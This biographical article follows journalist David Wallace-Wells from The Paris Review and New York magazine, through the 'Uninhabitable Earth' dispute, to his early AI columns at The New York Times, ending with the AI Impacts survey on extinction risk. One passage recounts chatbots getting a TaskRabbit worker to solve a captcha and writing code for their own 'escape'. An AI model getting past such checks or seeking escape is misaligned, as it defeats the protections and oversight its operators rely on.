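# David Wallace-Wells: his career from New York magazine to The New York Times, and how he came to write about AI

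## Editor at The Paris Review and New York magazine

David Wallace-Wells (born 1982) is an American journalist who writes about climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. He began as books editor of the daily newspaper The New York Sun and in 2008 became an editor at the literary quarterly The Paris Review. In 2011 he moved to New York magazine, where he held a series of editing posts and wrote "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 cover story about the worst possible effects of global warming. He expanded it into a bestselling book in 2019. The New York Times hired him in 2022 and has published his writing on AI. His brother Benjamin Wallace-Wells, a staff writer at The New Yorker, also writes about AI, and their bylines are easy to confuse.

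Wallace-Wells's writing on both climate and AI considers what to make of predicted catastrophe. In the AI debate, an existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Worries about existential risk from AI had reached general magazine readers well before Wallace-Wells wrote about them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiled Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who argued that AI could threaten humanity. According to the profile, many prominent researchers considered his basic views implausible or a distraction, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

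### The Paris Review, 2008 to 2011

Wallace-Wells came to science writing with a degree in history, which he earned at Brown University in 2004 after attending the University of Chicago, according to Family Action Network's *David Wallace-Wells*, a speaker biography. The Paris Review, his second known employer, was prestigious and had a small staff. Harold Humes, Peter Matthiessen and George Plimpton founded it in 1953, and Plimpton edited it for most of its life. Philip Gourevitch then ran it for five years, until Lorin Stein arrived from the book publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux in 2010, according to Highbrow Magazine's *Lorin Stein, The Paris Review's Wonderboy, Channels the Late, Great George Plimpton*. Wallace-Wells therefore worked under both Gourevitch and Stein.

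Most short biographies call him a former deputy editor of The Paris Review and give no dates. According to the magazine's notice for a bookshop event in autumn 2010, he had been an editor there since 2008 and was then senior editor. He left for New York magazine in 2011, so he probably held the deputy title only for his last months. The same notice lists him as an associate director of an art gallery and a contributor to The Nation, The New Republic, Newsweek and Slate.

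In one of those outside pieces, "The Pirate's Prophet" for The Nation, Wallace-Wells criticized the writer Lewis Hyde. An earlier profiler of Hyde, on whose reporting the piece partly relied, wrote to the magazine, calling the article a "hit piece" and accusing Wallace-Wells of misrepresenting the evidence to make Hyde look like a starry-eyed Romantic. *David Wallace-Wells*, The Nation's page of his contributions, includes the letter. The letter gives one side of a dispute in which its writer had a stake, but it does establish that Wallace-Wells was a combative critic before he was a science writer.

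### The interview with William Gibson

Editors at The Paris Review, a small quarterly, choose and edit the stories, and some also conduct the long author interviews for which it is best known. In the winter of 2010–11, Wallace-Wells went to Vancouver to interview William Gibson, the science-fiction novelist whose first book, *Neuromancer* (1984), popularised the word "cyberspace". The interview came out in issue 197, in summer 2011.

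In the introduction to his interview with Gibson for The Paris Review (2011), Wallace-Wells described the nine novels as a subtle meditation on how technology transforms culture. He credited the books of the 1990s with "prescient" versions of reality television and celebrity journalism. But he noted that Gibson resists being called a visionary, and Gibson spent much of the interview explaining why.

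Asked where cyberspace came from, Gibson said he had the word before he knew what it meant. He had wanted a setting to replace the spaceship, which did not interest him. Walking past a video arcade, he saw children so absorbed that they seemed to want to be inside the games. Then a bus-stop poster for a small Apple computer persuaded him that everyone would own such a machine and want to live in it, and he assumed that the space behind all the screens would be a single place. He tried "infospace" and "dataspace" on a yellow pad before choosing "cyberspace", which he liked because it sounded meaningful "while still being essentially hollow".

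Gibson claimed little foresight about cyberspace. Computer people told him there would never be enough bandwidth for it. He scarcely knew what bandwidth was, and they turned out to be wrong. But nearly everything he had made up to fill cyberspace seemed dated as soon as the real internet arrived, and only the word lasted. He had also written it as a psychedelic thrill, while suspecting that in a more accurate extrapolation his characters would barely notice it. He pointed out that people now go online to talk to their mothers and swap pie recipes.

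Wallace-Wells asked whether fiction should be predictive. Gibson thought not, or not particularly, and called the record of futurism in science fiction "quite shabby". He said used bookstores are full of visionary texts that nobody has heard of, usually for good reasons. In effect, he was saying that the genre looks more far-sighted than it was because readers remember the few forecasts that came true and never see the rest. Wallace-Wells then raised a remark from Gibson's own earlier writing, that science fiction is always a treatment of the present. Gibson still agreed, because anyone who extrapolates has to start from a present and "nobody can know the real future". A novel about an imagined future is therefore bound to be about the moment in which its author wrote it, and it starts to go out of date when he types the final period. Boing Boing (2011) ran an excerpt that October that opened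 with this exchange.

Gibson offered *Neuromancer* as an example against himself. The novel contains no sign that the United States still exists as a political entity, while the Soviet Union looms in the background, and history went roughly the other way. In the full text in The Paris Review, he recalled that in 1981 intelligent people assumed the world might end any day. The novel's politics came from his choice to write a nuclear war that stopped after a few cities, which he called a "conscious act of imaginative optimism". When Wallace-Wells remarked that readers often call the result dystopian, Gibson answered that people in much of the world had worse lives than his characters and would jump on a plane to get to the novel's world.

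Gibson was more willing to generalise about technology itself, though he denied having a theory. He argued that new technologies drive social change, that nobody legislates them into existence, and that their strongest effects are always the ones no one anticipated. The inventors of the pager, for example, never imagined that it would reorganise urban drug dealing, or that cities would eventually remove pay phones to keep dealers from using them. He said that after the Second World War, nuclear anxiety aside, people had assumed they were in control of technology, but by 2011 they were more likely to feel that it controlled them. When Wallace-Wells asked whether he saw technology as evolving in a straight line, Gibson replied that he mainly saw how it was distributed. The poorer people are, he said, the less of the newest technology reaches them, with the mobile internet as the exception.

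Gibson also joked about extinction. He thought humanity's digital memory stood a good chance of outliving the species, and he imagined the descendants of our machines meeting intelligent aliens and showing them a PowerPoint about ancestors "made out of meat". Near the end he argued that a plain description of the contemporary world would have failed as a proposal for a science-fiction novel in 1981, because it had too many plots. When Wallace-Wells asked him to name them, Gibson began with the discovery that fossil fuels were destabilising the climate, then listed AIDS, the September 11 attacks and the wars that followed. Wallace-Wells replied that Gibson hadn't even gotten to the technology.

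Any connection between that line's jump from climate to technology and Wallace-Wells's later career is a fairly weak inference, because the opinions are Gibson's and an interviewer may draw out ideas he does not share. But in the interview, six years before his climate essay and twelve before he wrote about AI for the Times, Wallace-Wells did ask someone who imagined futures for a living how far anyone should trust such visions, and Gibson argued at length for scepticism.

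### New York magazine

Wallace-Wells joined New York in 2011 as literary editor, became features director in 2016 and deputy editor in 2017, according to Nantucket Book Festival's *David Wallace-Wells*. A literary editor at a general magazine usually handles its book coverage. His later posts carried wider responsibilities. Genevieve Smith became features director in April 2019, and when New York Magazine (2023) promoted her, editor-in-chief David Haskell credited her with overseeing hundreds of "enterprise stories" (reported pieces that a magazine initiates itself) and leading its team of longform editors and writers. Alexis Swerdloff took the title of deputy editor after Wallace-Wells, and her job was to help assign features, guide the production of the print magazine and develop special projects, according to MediaPost's *'New York' Announces New Editorial Roles*. She also kept charge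 of the magazine's shopping site, so his job probably differed from hers in its details.

His last title at the magazine was editor at large, a post that freed him to write more, chiefly about COVID-19 and climate change. Some short biographies omit it. Georgetown University's *David Wallace-Wells*, which accompanied a 2024 event, goes straight from deputy editor to the Times. Haskell announced the change in the same staff memo as Swerdloff's promotion, which Ahmed (2021) reported on 18 February 2021 in *NY Magazine promotes Swerdloff to post of deputy editor*, so Wallace-Wells changed jobs in or very close to that month. He had been deputy editor for about four years, and wrote both the climate essay and the book while helping to run the magazine.

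As deputy editor he took up forecasting as a subject. In 2018 he and Max Read hosted New York Magazine's *2038*, a podcast in which experts described life twenty years ahead and defended their predictions against the hosts' questions. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted a return to the rancorous politics of the nineteenth century. Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, discussed when driverless cars would arrive. Paul Ford expected computers to disappear into clothes and household objects, but not to work especially well there. One listener complained in a review that the guests only reinforced the hosts' worldview, "which is pessimistic in the extreme".

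Editors don't sign the articles they edit, so the features Wallace-Wells wrote himself are the best evidence of his interests before 2017. He wrote only a few, on varied subjects. Longform's *David Wallace-Wells*, an index of magazine writing, lists a March 2014 profile of Benjamin Kunkel, a novelist who had become a Marxist intellectual, and an August 2016 account of a panic at New York's JFK airport. The one clear piece of science writing is "The Blight of the Honeybee", from June 2015.

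He began that article with Dave Hackenberg, a beekeeper who in 2006 inspected 2,400 hives wintering in Florida and found 400 of them empty. Earlier die-offs had left bodies for pathologists to study, but these bees "had just disappeared", in the passage reproduced in The Cultural Gutter's *The Blight of the Honey Bee* (2015). A decade of public alarm followed. Wallace-Wells blamed the varroa mite, a newer class of pesticides called neonicotinoids, and the stress of industrial farming, and argued that together they did more harm than any of them alone. Beekeepers truck their hives from farm to farm, and at each stop the bees may eat a single crop for a month, which he compared to a person living on nothing but bananas.

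In WBUR's *Turns Out Bees Are Like Us* (2015), a radio interview about the article, Wallace-Wells said that bees had become a symbol of environmental catastrophe but were "not in any danger at all", although the beekeepers might be. The deaths, he said, "just reflect agribusiness". Nearly all American honeybees live in managed colonies. Beekeepers breed replacements every off-season, consumers cover the cost through slightly higher food prices, and by his account the total population was at an all-time high. He spoke loosely of 40 percent of colonies dying every year for a decade, whereas the programme's own figures were 42 percent for the latest year and between 29 and 46 percent in each of the five years before it. His argument does not depend on the exact rate, since the population can remain stable as long as someone pays to replace the dead bees.

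The airport story was also about fear that exceeded the threat. Travellers at JFK fled from a gunman who did not exist, and Wallace-Wells wrote that the night was "in every respect but the violence, a mass shooting". On WNYC, a New York public radio station, he discussed how the smallest hint of danger had turned a crowd into a mob. He was about to conclude that people feared climate change too little. He told his interviewer Zuckerman, in *David Wallace-Wells on His Growing Optimism for the Planet's Future*, that in 2016 he was keeping an eye on "the future news", and that the climate findings in obscure academic papers were far more frightening than anything journalists had told him.

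## The Uninhabitable Earth, the 2017 essay and the 2019 book

Late on Sunday, 9 July 2017, New York published online the cover story that Wallace-Wells had built from those academic papers. "The Uninhabitable Earth" was about 7,000 words long, and in its first sentence he promised readers that global warming is "worse than you think". He described worst-case scenarios, which are projections of what happens if emissions stay very high and the climate responds strongly. These are not the most likely outcomes, and he told readers early on that he was not making predictions, because the outcome would depend largely on human choices. He thought people had come to picture climate change as little more than rising seas, and so had missed most of what it could do to them.

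### What the essay claimed

Most of the essay describes the dangers one at a time. At four degrees Celsius of warming, Wallace-Wells wrote, a normal summer in Europe would be like the heat wave of 2003, when up to 2,000 people died each day. At six degrees, any summer labour would be impossible in the lower Mississippi Valley. He used a rule of thumb that yields of staple cereals fall by 10 percent for each degree of warming. By that rule, a planet five degrees warmer in 2100 may have 50 percent less grain to feed 50 percent more people. Mosquitoes would carry malaria and dengue toward places like Maine and France, and melting ice might release old diseases.

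He also expected drought, heat and crop failure to bring "perpetual war" to unstable regions. The New Republic's *The Power and Peril of Climate Disaster Porn* quoted that phrase when it called the essay a horror story. Economies would shrink too, and the book that followed put the loss at 23 percent of potential global income by 2100 if emissions continue unchecked. New York's publicity went further than the essay. Its summary, which appears in Fonts In Use's *New York magazine, July 10–23, 2017*, described half the food for twice as many people, whereas Wallace-Wells had written 50 percent more people.

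Wallace-Wells wrote in his introduction to the annotated edition of *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2017), which New York published on 14 July, that the essay had become the most-read story in the magazine's history, but he gave no readership figures. According to the author's blurb at Karnac Books, a bookseller, the story reached millions of readers on its first day. Outsiders cannot check the record because only the magazine could see its own traffic, but other figures are consistent with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017), using the tracking service CrowdTangle, reported that people had shared the story on Facebook more than 132,000 times by 10 July. It also reported a reach of over 50 million people, but that figure includes everyone whose timeline carried a link, and far fewer will have read the 7,000-word essay.

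### The scientists' objections

The best-known critic was Michael Mann, a climatologist at Pennsylvania State University whose 1999 "hockey stick" graph shows global temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Wallace-Wells had interviewed him for the essay but did not quote him. In a Facebook post that Common Dreams republished as *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017), Mann objected to the "doomist framing", which he thought would persuade readers that the problem had no solution. He disputed one statement on Arctic methane and another on satellite records. He also read the essay as arguing that the Earth would be uninhabitable by the end of the century. The title suggests this, but in the text Wallace-Wells wrote only that parts of the Earth would probably become close to uninhabitable.

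Within days, sixteen scientists reviewed the essay more fully for Climate Feedback (2017), a project in which researchers check popular climate stories, and rated its scientific credibility "low". Most tagged it as alarmist, imprecise or unclear, and misleading. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017) contains their claim-by-claim comments.

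The methane passage drew the most technical replies. Wallace-Wells had written that Arctic permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds twice as much carbon as is now "wrecking the atmosphere", that all of it was due for release, and that part would emerge as methane, with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory answered that old permafrost carbon escapes mostly as carbon dioxide, with little released as methane. He also thought 86 was the wrong number because it compares equal masses of the two gases, when the comparison here should be per carbon atom. A molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 44 units and a molecule of methane 16, and each contains one carbon atom, so the figure falls by a factor of 44/16, or 2.75, to about 31.

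David Archer of the University of Chicago added that methane is short-lived, and that most of what escapes now will have turned into carbon dioxide by the time temperatures peak. Vasilii Petrenko of the University of Rochester had ice-core evidence that old carbon, the kind held in permafrost, played no large part in a rapid rise in methane during a warm spell 11,600 years ago. Neither Koven nor Petrenko ruled out something worse, but Petrenko thought it unlikely.

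Wallace-Wells misread the satellite data. He reported that, according to new measurements, warming since 1998 had run at more than double the rate scientists had assumed. Carl Mears of Remote Sensing Systems, which produced the data, confirmed that its revised record showed a warming trend about 2.6 times that of the old version for 1998 to 2016. But 1998 was exceptionally hot, so any trend that starts there looks small and the ratio between two such trends looks large. Starting in 1999 cuts the factor to 1.6. Mann pointed out that this one record had shown less warming than the others, and that the revision brought it into line with them. The correction barely changed scientists' estimate of how fast the planet was warming.

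Those two statements got most of the attention, but the problems with the essay's claims about food matter more because its forecast of famine depends on those claims. David Battisti of the University of Washington, whose research Wallace-Wells had cited, said the 10 percent rule comes from controlled field sites and describes the effect of local warming when nothing else changes. Alexis Berg of Harvard noted that the multiplication assumes every crop already grows at its best temperature, and he knew of no study that projected a 50 percent global decline. Wallace-Wells had also called predictions of unprecedented drought in nearly every food-growing region "basically unanimous". According to Battisti, the models consistently project drying in only a few places, such as southern Europe and northern and southern Africa. Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, said more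 drought in one region generally means less in another, so the droughts would not all happen at once.

Several reviewers were less concerned with any single error than with the lack of probabilities for the outcomes the essay described. Daniel Swain of the University of California thought Wallace-Wells had accurately described some of the direst consequences but not how likely they were. Berg sympathised with the project and agreed that scientists dwell too much on median outcomes, but still found the essay misleading because it lacked even a rough discussion of probability. Kristie Ebi of the University of Washington pointed out that the heat projections left out air conditioning, cooling centres and acclimatisation, all of which lower the risk.

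Some of the sixteen dissented. Archer listed several inaccurate statements but judged the overall thrust "not wrong, wildly misleading, or out of bounds". Victor Venema of the University of Bonn argued that unlikely outcomes are worth writing about because they make up a large part of the total risk, though he too found that the errors tended to exaggerate.

### His reply, and the argument about fear

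Wallace-Wells responded on 11 July, when he published his unedited interview with Mann as *Scientist Michael Mann on 'Low-Probability But Catastrophic' Climate Scenarios* (2017). It was part of a series of long conversations with climate researchers that also included James Hansen and Wallace Broecker. In the introduction he wrote that he did not believe the planet would become uninhabitable in 2100. He granted that the satellite revision meant less to specialists than to journalists watching from afar. He conceded less on methane, saying that he had raised permafrost to show how uncertain the models are and that none of his scenarios relied on a dramatic release. They relied on the high end of a projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. That projection gave roughly a 5 percent chance of eight degrees of warming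 by 2100 if emissions went on as usual, which is the kind of number Berg had asked for.

The annotated edition of 14 July gave sources for the essay's claims and listed four corrections and adjustments, which Wallace-Wells called minor. Science Feedback records the new wording of two statements. In the satellite sentence, the underlying story is now described as "considerably less alarming than the headlines". The essay had also claimed that temperatures can shift by ten degrees or more in a decade, which Berg could match only to Greenland; this became five degrees in thirteen years. The grain arithmetic and the methane sentence are not among the listed changes. The corrections were minor, as Wallace-Wells said, but he made none in response to several more significant objections.

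On 30 November, Wallace-Wells and Mann discussed the essay in public at New York University, with Robert Lee Hotz, a science writer at The Wall Street Journal, as moderator, according to NYU's *The 'Doomed Earth' Controversy* (2017). Wallace-Wells made a further concession on methane, saying he would leave out the comments on its release if he were writing the piece again.

The other dispute, which no correction could settle, was about whether frightening people makes them act. Mann thought that exaggeration feeds a "paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness". Crowder (2017), in *The perils of maximal climate dystopia*, likened the essay to the panic of someone lying awake at 3 a.m. Wallace-Wells believed that complacency was a far bigger problem than fatalism, wrote that he didn't understand what "too scared" would mean, and accepted the label of alarmist. Zuckerman reported that the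 conventional wisdom at the time was that climate stories should inspire, but that Wallace-Wells felt most of them had failed to convey the urgency. He also argued that people easily imagine a future much like the present, so they treat the middling forecast as the worst case. He thought that describing the real worst case would give them a second anchor.

A defence of the essay, reprinted by MR Online, questions the research behind the criticism. It argues that studies in which fear backfires usually test individuals' short-term reactions to a message in a laboratory, whereas public opinion on climate forms socially and over years. It also argues that even if fear works only alongside hope, not every article has to supply both. That is a good reason to doubt that fear never works, but it isn't evidence that fear worked here, and neither Mann nor Wallace-Wells offered evidence of what the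 essay's readers went on to do. The defence is weaker on accuracy. It finds only one error and one borderline case because it considers Mann's two objections and none of those in the longer review.

### The 2019 book

Tim Duggan Books, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth: Life After Warming* on 19 February 2019. Some listings give 16 April, which must be wrong for the first edition, since The Economist, The Guardian and Slate had all reviewed the book by the end of February.

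Wallace-Wells expanded the essay's list of dangers into twelve chapters, which form the second of the book's four parts. One covers sea-level rise, which he had set aside in 2017, and others cover wildfire and fresh water. The third part is about culture and politics, with chapters on storytelling, capitalism, technology, consumption, history and ethics. He states that the book is about what warming means for the way people live, not about the science of warming.

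The book also argues more firmly about responsibility. More than half of all the carbon from fossil fuels entered the atmosphere in the previous three decades, so people now alive did most of the damage and can still limit it. Wallace-Wells thinks individual diets matter far less than policy, and he calls conscious consumption a cop-out.

Some passages in the book read like answers to the 2017 reviewers. Wallace-Wells separates two sources of uncertainty, how much people will emit and how the climate will respond, and gives a central estimate of about 3.2 degrees of warming if countries keep all their Paris commitments. He still describes the world as on course for more than four degrees by 2100, though his outlook had become less dire by the time he spoke to WJCT News (2022). He also cites a high-end United Nations estimate of a billion or more refugees within thirty years. He concedes that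 the true number will almost surely be lower than such estimates, but defends quoting them because they show the limits of what is possible. But he also suggests that they may prove better guides than that, since the optimists have never been right.

He also revised individual claims. In the essay, he wrote that greenhouse warming "caused" every mass extinction except the one that killed the dinosaurs. Lee Kump of Pennsylvania State University objected that one of them happened during a glaciation, and in the book Wallace-Wells wrote only that those extinctions "involved" such warming. Mann wrote in his later book, *The New Climate War*, that the blatant errors were largely gone from the book version but that the doomist framing remained.

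Reviewers were mostly kinder than the scientists had been. Farhad Manjoo of The New York Times called the book the most terrifying he had ever read, and The Economist said readers should be as alarmed as its author, according to quotations Penguin Random House selected for its page on *The Uninhabitable Earth*. In The Irish Times, John Gibbons complained that Wallace-Wells had written almost entirely about harm to people and neglected other species. Opinion about climate change had also shifted by then. Ishak (2019), in *Facing the Climate Crisis*, dated the shift to October 2018, when the IPCC issued a stark report by 91 authors and editors from 40 countries. The report made alarm respectable but did not show that the essay's disputed figures were correct.

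The book reached number one on The New York Times best-seller list, according to his Nantucket Book Festival biography. Total sales figures do not appear to be public. In January 2020, HBO Max announced a drama series based on the book, with Adam McKay as executive producer.

### "The Church of Technology"

The third part of the book contains Wallace-Wells's earliest known extended discussion of AI risk. In the chapter on capitalism, he remarks that people find the monsters they create more intimidating than those they inherit. They feel able to manage a water supply or save an endangered species if they choose to, but not to control the internet, which they built. He connects this to the widespread fear of AI, and he applies the idea to Silicon Valley in the chapter "The Church of Technology."

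Wallace-Wells observes that few technology founders and investors, with the exception of Bill Gates, seem seriously concerned about climate change. Some consider the problem practically solved. He says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, believes rapid technological change has made a solution inevitable, perhaps through AI. Others in the industry regard AI with "blind terror". Wallace-Wells traces both attitudes to the belief that technology contains all other problems and their solutions. People who believe this think only technology can threaten technology, so they fear runaway AI more than runaway climate change.

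Wallace-Wells takes a second explanation for Silicon Valley's fear of AI from an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, which he quotes at length and returned to in 2026. Chiang considers a hypothetical AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys whatever is in its way. He says it behaves as every tech start-up would like to, growing exponentially and crushing competitors until it has a monopoly. Superintelligence is so poorly defined, Chiang argues, that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for people to follow. In his view, people in Silicon Valley imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they know, and their fears about AI are unwitting descriptions of themselves.

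Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whom The New Yorker had profiled in 2015, doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because he worried about both dangers. As Wallace-Wells acknowledges, Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes climate change among its 23 entries. Bostrom sorted them into four groups:

- "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. Climate change is here, beside a badly programmed superintelligence.
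- "Crunches" leave people alive but permanently stop them from developing into something more than human. Resource depletion is here.
- "Shrieks" lead to a posthuman state, but a narrow and undesirable one.
- "Whimpers" lead to a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses what people value.

Wallace-Wells objects that three of Bostrom's four groups of existential risks are measured against a posthuman future. As he reads Bostrom, this makes it humanity's purpose to produce its successor. He calls this a technological rapture that would leave behind the billions of people without broadband, in the world that climate change is now damaging. He overstates the case when he says that only the account of bangs mentions humanity, since the definition of a crunch that he quotes refers to humankind and to human life continuing. But this mistake doesn't change the fact that the standard is a posthuman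 one.

His evidence about the industry is thin and consists largely of stories about famous men. Peter Thiel, an investor, bought land in New Zealand where he might ride out a social collapse, and Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator and later chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly made a down payment on a service to upload his brain. Wallace-Wells cites no survey of what technologists believed, and he does not examine whether AI is dangerous. He explains why the fear appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but it could be well founded even if it flatters them. He had asked readers to take a 5 percent chance of climate catastrophe seriously, but he did not consider whether a similar chance of AI catastrophe deserved the same attention.

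The rest of the chapter is about diffusion, meaning how, and how fast, a technology spreads into everyday use after it is invented. Wallace-Wells quotes William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, a theme Gibson had touched on in their interview eight years earlier. More than a decade after the iPhone's launch, fewer than 10 percent of the world's people used one. The price of solar power had fallen by over 80 percent since 2009, yet by his account renewables' share of the world's energy had not grown in 25 years, because countries added the new capacity without replacing the old. He concludes that invention is often the easy part, and cites a 2018 MIT Technology Review estimate that the world would need four hundred years to finish changing its energy system at the current pace.

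## The move to The New York Times and the first writing on AI, 2022 to 2023

Wallace-Wells spent his last two years at New York writing mainly about COVID-19. Ahmed (2022), in *Wallace-Wells to cover climate change and more for the NY Times*, described him as the magazine's "chief chronicler of the pandemic", who analysed both the science and the policy. In the summer of 2021, as the Delta variant spread, he published "Don't Panic, But Breakthrough Cases May Be a Bigger Problem Than You've Been Told", about infections in vaccinated people. In *Episode 56* of the podcast Time Sensitive, he and Zuckerman discussed the many parallels he saw between the pandemic and climate change, and people's troubling capacity to get used to disasters. In March 2022, in *Still Yawning at the Apocalypse*, one of his last pieces for the magazine, he asked why the world was ignoring the latest United Nations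 climate report.

### Two jobs at the Times

Ahmed reported Wallace-Wells's move to The New York Times on 28 March 2022. Wallace-Wells started in April, after 11 years at New York magazine. The Times hired him to write a weekly newsletter for its Opinion section about the climate, technology and the planet's future, and to be a staff writer at The New York Times Magazine, with a regular column and feature-length stories.

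The Times runs Opinion separately from its newsroom, and Opinion writers argue for their own views. The Magazine is part of the newsroom and mostly publishes long reported articles. The difference matters when reading Wallace-Wells because his big climate essay of 2022 ran in the Magazine, while his first column on AI ran in Opinion. His newsletter had begun by 1 August 2022, when The Slowdown's *David Wallace-Wells's New Climate Newsletter Is a Must-Read* recommended it and mentioned its "tinges of optimism".

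The titles given for his two jobs vary by source. In one week of November 2022, a radio host introduced him as a staff writer for both the Magazine and the Opinion pages, while WBUR (2022) called him a columnist for the Magazine and an opinion writer for the paper. Georgetown University called him a "columnist and staff writer" in 2024, and the University of Colorado called him a "columnist and opinion writer". These titles probably all describe the posts he took in 2022 rather than a series of promotions.

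### "Beyond Catastrophe"

The Magazine published "Beyond Catastrophe: A New Climate Reality Is Coming Into View" on 26 October 2022, shortly before a United Nations climate conference in Egypt. *Beyond Catastrophe* begins, "You can never really see the future, only imagine it" (Wallace-Wells, 2022). Gibson had told Wallace-Wells something similar in 2011.

A few years earlier, he wrote, most scientists had warned that business as usual would bring four or even five degrees Celsius of warming. They now thought two to three degrees most likely this century, in a world already 1.2 degrees hotter than before industrialisation. He concluded that "we have cut expected warming almost in half in just five years". That is about right, since the middle of the range fell from 4.5 degrees to 2.5, or by 44 percent. He attributed the change to cheaper renewable energy, a worldwide political movement, more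 serious policy, and a clearer picture of how the world would get its energy.

That clearer picture was largely about coal, he explained in Fresh Air's *A new climate reality is taking shape as renewables become widespread* (2022). Energy modellers had expected poorer countries to industrialise by burning coal, as China had, and rich countries to return to it because it was so cheap. In some projections, the world burned five times as much coal in 2100 as in 2000. His interviewer, Dave Davies, said one expert in the essay attributed about half of the improvement in the outlook to correcting this assumption.

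So "we have cut" somewhat overstates what people did, since part of the warming that disappeared from the forecasts was never likely to happen. But that part is hard to separate from the warming people prevented, because coal looks less attractive partly as a result of its competitors getting cheaper. Wallace-Wells said on Fresh Air that since 2010 the cost of solar power had fallen by 85 to 90 percent, wind power by 60 to 80 percent and batteries by 80 to 90 percent. On politics, he recalled that when he finished his book in the autumn of 2018 he had never heard of Greta Thunberg, who had just begun her school strike outside the Swedish parliament. Four years later she was the best-known face of a movement of tens of millions.

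He kept the label of alarmist. "I'm scared even at 1.2 degrees," he told Davies. In a thread about the essay, Wallace-Wells (2022) wrote that delay had put the best outcomes out of reach, while action had made the worst much less likely. He now expected floods that used to come once a century to hit many places every year, and outdoor work in summer to be routinely dangerous in parts of South Asia and the Middle East. He did not expect civilisation to collapse or humanity to die out. On WBUR he described this future as "post normal, post safe, and yet sub-apocalyptic".

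If the worst was unlikely but serious damage was certain, the practical question was how to live with the damage. Wallace-Wells described sea gates for New York Harbor and a barrier near Houston, each costing tens of billions of dollars, and wind and solar farms that would cover an area of the United States larger than Maine. He called this "less of a scientific question than a political question", and seven months later he said much the same about AI.

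### How he came to AI

Wallace-Wells does not appear to have explained in public why he took up AI, but his interest is unsurprising. His newsletter's remit had included technology from the start, and he had written about Silicon Valley's fear of AI in "The Church of Technology". Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. Wallace-Wells (2025) later wrote in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that it had reached 100 million monthly users, a large minority of whom were "freaking out about living inside the movie 'Her'", a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

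By March 2023, the Times had published many pieces on AI. Wallace-Wells's fellow Opinion writer Ezra Klein had written a column about it. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by three outside contributors (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Three days later, on 27 March, the Times published Wallace-Wells's "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us".

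Wallace-Wells began the column with the panic over many news stories about unnerving chatbots, as Carmona (2023) recounts in a Spanish summary for the National Autonomous University of Mexico. One chatbot had hired a worker through the odd-jobs service TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and another had written code for its own "escape". Wallace-Wells pointed out that both chatbots were following people's instructions. He compared the reaction to what the Victorian critic John Ruskin called the pathetic fallacy, the habit of seeing human feelings in things that have none.

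He then described the pessimists' views. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, thought human history was a bad omen, since people had wiped out rivals that threatened them or showed signs of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, believed nobody could now stop its development and everyone would probably die. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime.

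Klein had asked why anyone would keep building something they thought might kill them. Wallace-Wells answered that expert opinion contained some of what Carmona renders as a soft millenarianism, a half-religious expectation that history is about to end or be transformed. He considered apocalyptic thinking a permanent part of human culture. In his view, climate change and the pandemic were better-founded dangers and were already here, so focusing too early on a machine that did not exist would take attention away from them. But he did not think people should simply dismiss AI dystopias, because that could make matters worse.

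As in "The Church of Technology", he explained why the people building AI might believe in the danger without showing that they were wrong. He therefore needed another reason to rank AI below climate change, and the one he gave was that climate change is already happening. That is a reason to act on climate now, but it doesn't show that a future danger can wait. The argument is especially weak coming from him, because he had spent 2017 urging people to think about the year 2100.

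### The survey behind the column

Wallace-Wells used a survey of machine-learning researchers to show what AI experts believed, as did many others that spring. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists ten notable works that cite the survey, five of them from the Times, including his column. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had presented papers at either of two leading conferences in 2021. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17 percent.

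The researchers first asked people to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Answers varied widely, with 48 percent of respondents putting the chance at 10 percent or more and 25 percent putting it at zero.

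"Extremely bad" could include outcomes well short of extinction, so AI Impacts also asked some respondents more specifically for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median was again 5 percent. Others got the same question restricted to cases in which people fail to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent.

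Those last two estimates can't both be right, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI and can't be more likely than all kinds together. AI Impacts suggested that the groups might have differed by chance, or that a more detailed story seems more probable than a vague one. The groups were also small. About 149 people answered the general question on extinction and 162 the one on control, mainly because the survey gave each person only a random selection of questions. The comparison to a plane with worried engineers therefore has weak support if it refers to the median of 10 percent, which came from the 162 answers about control.

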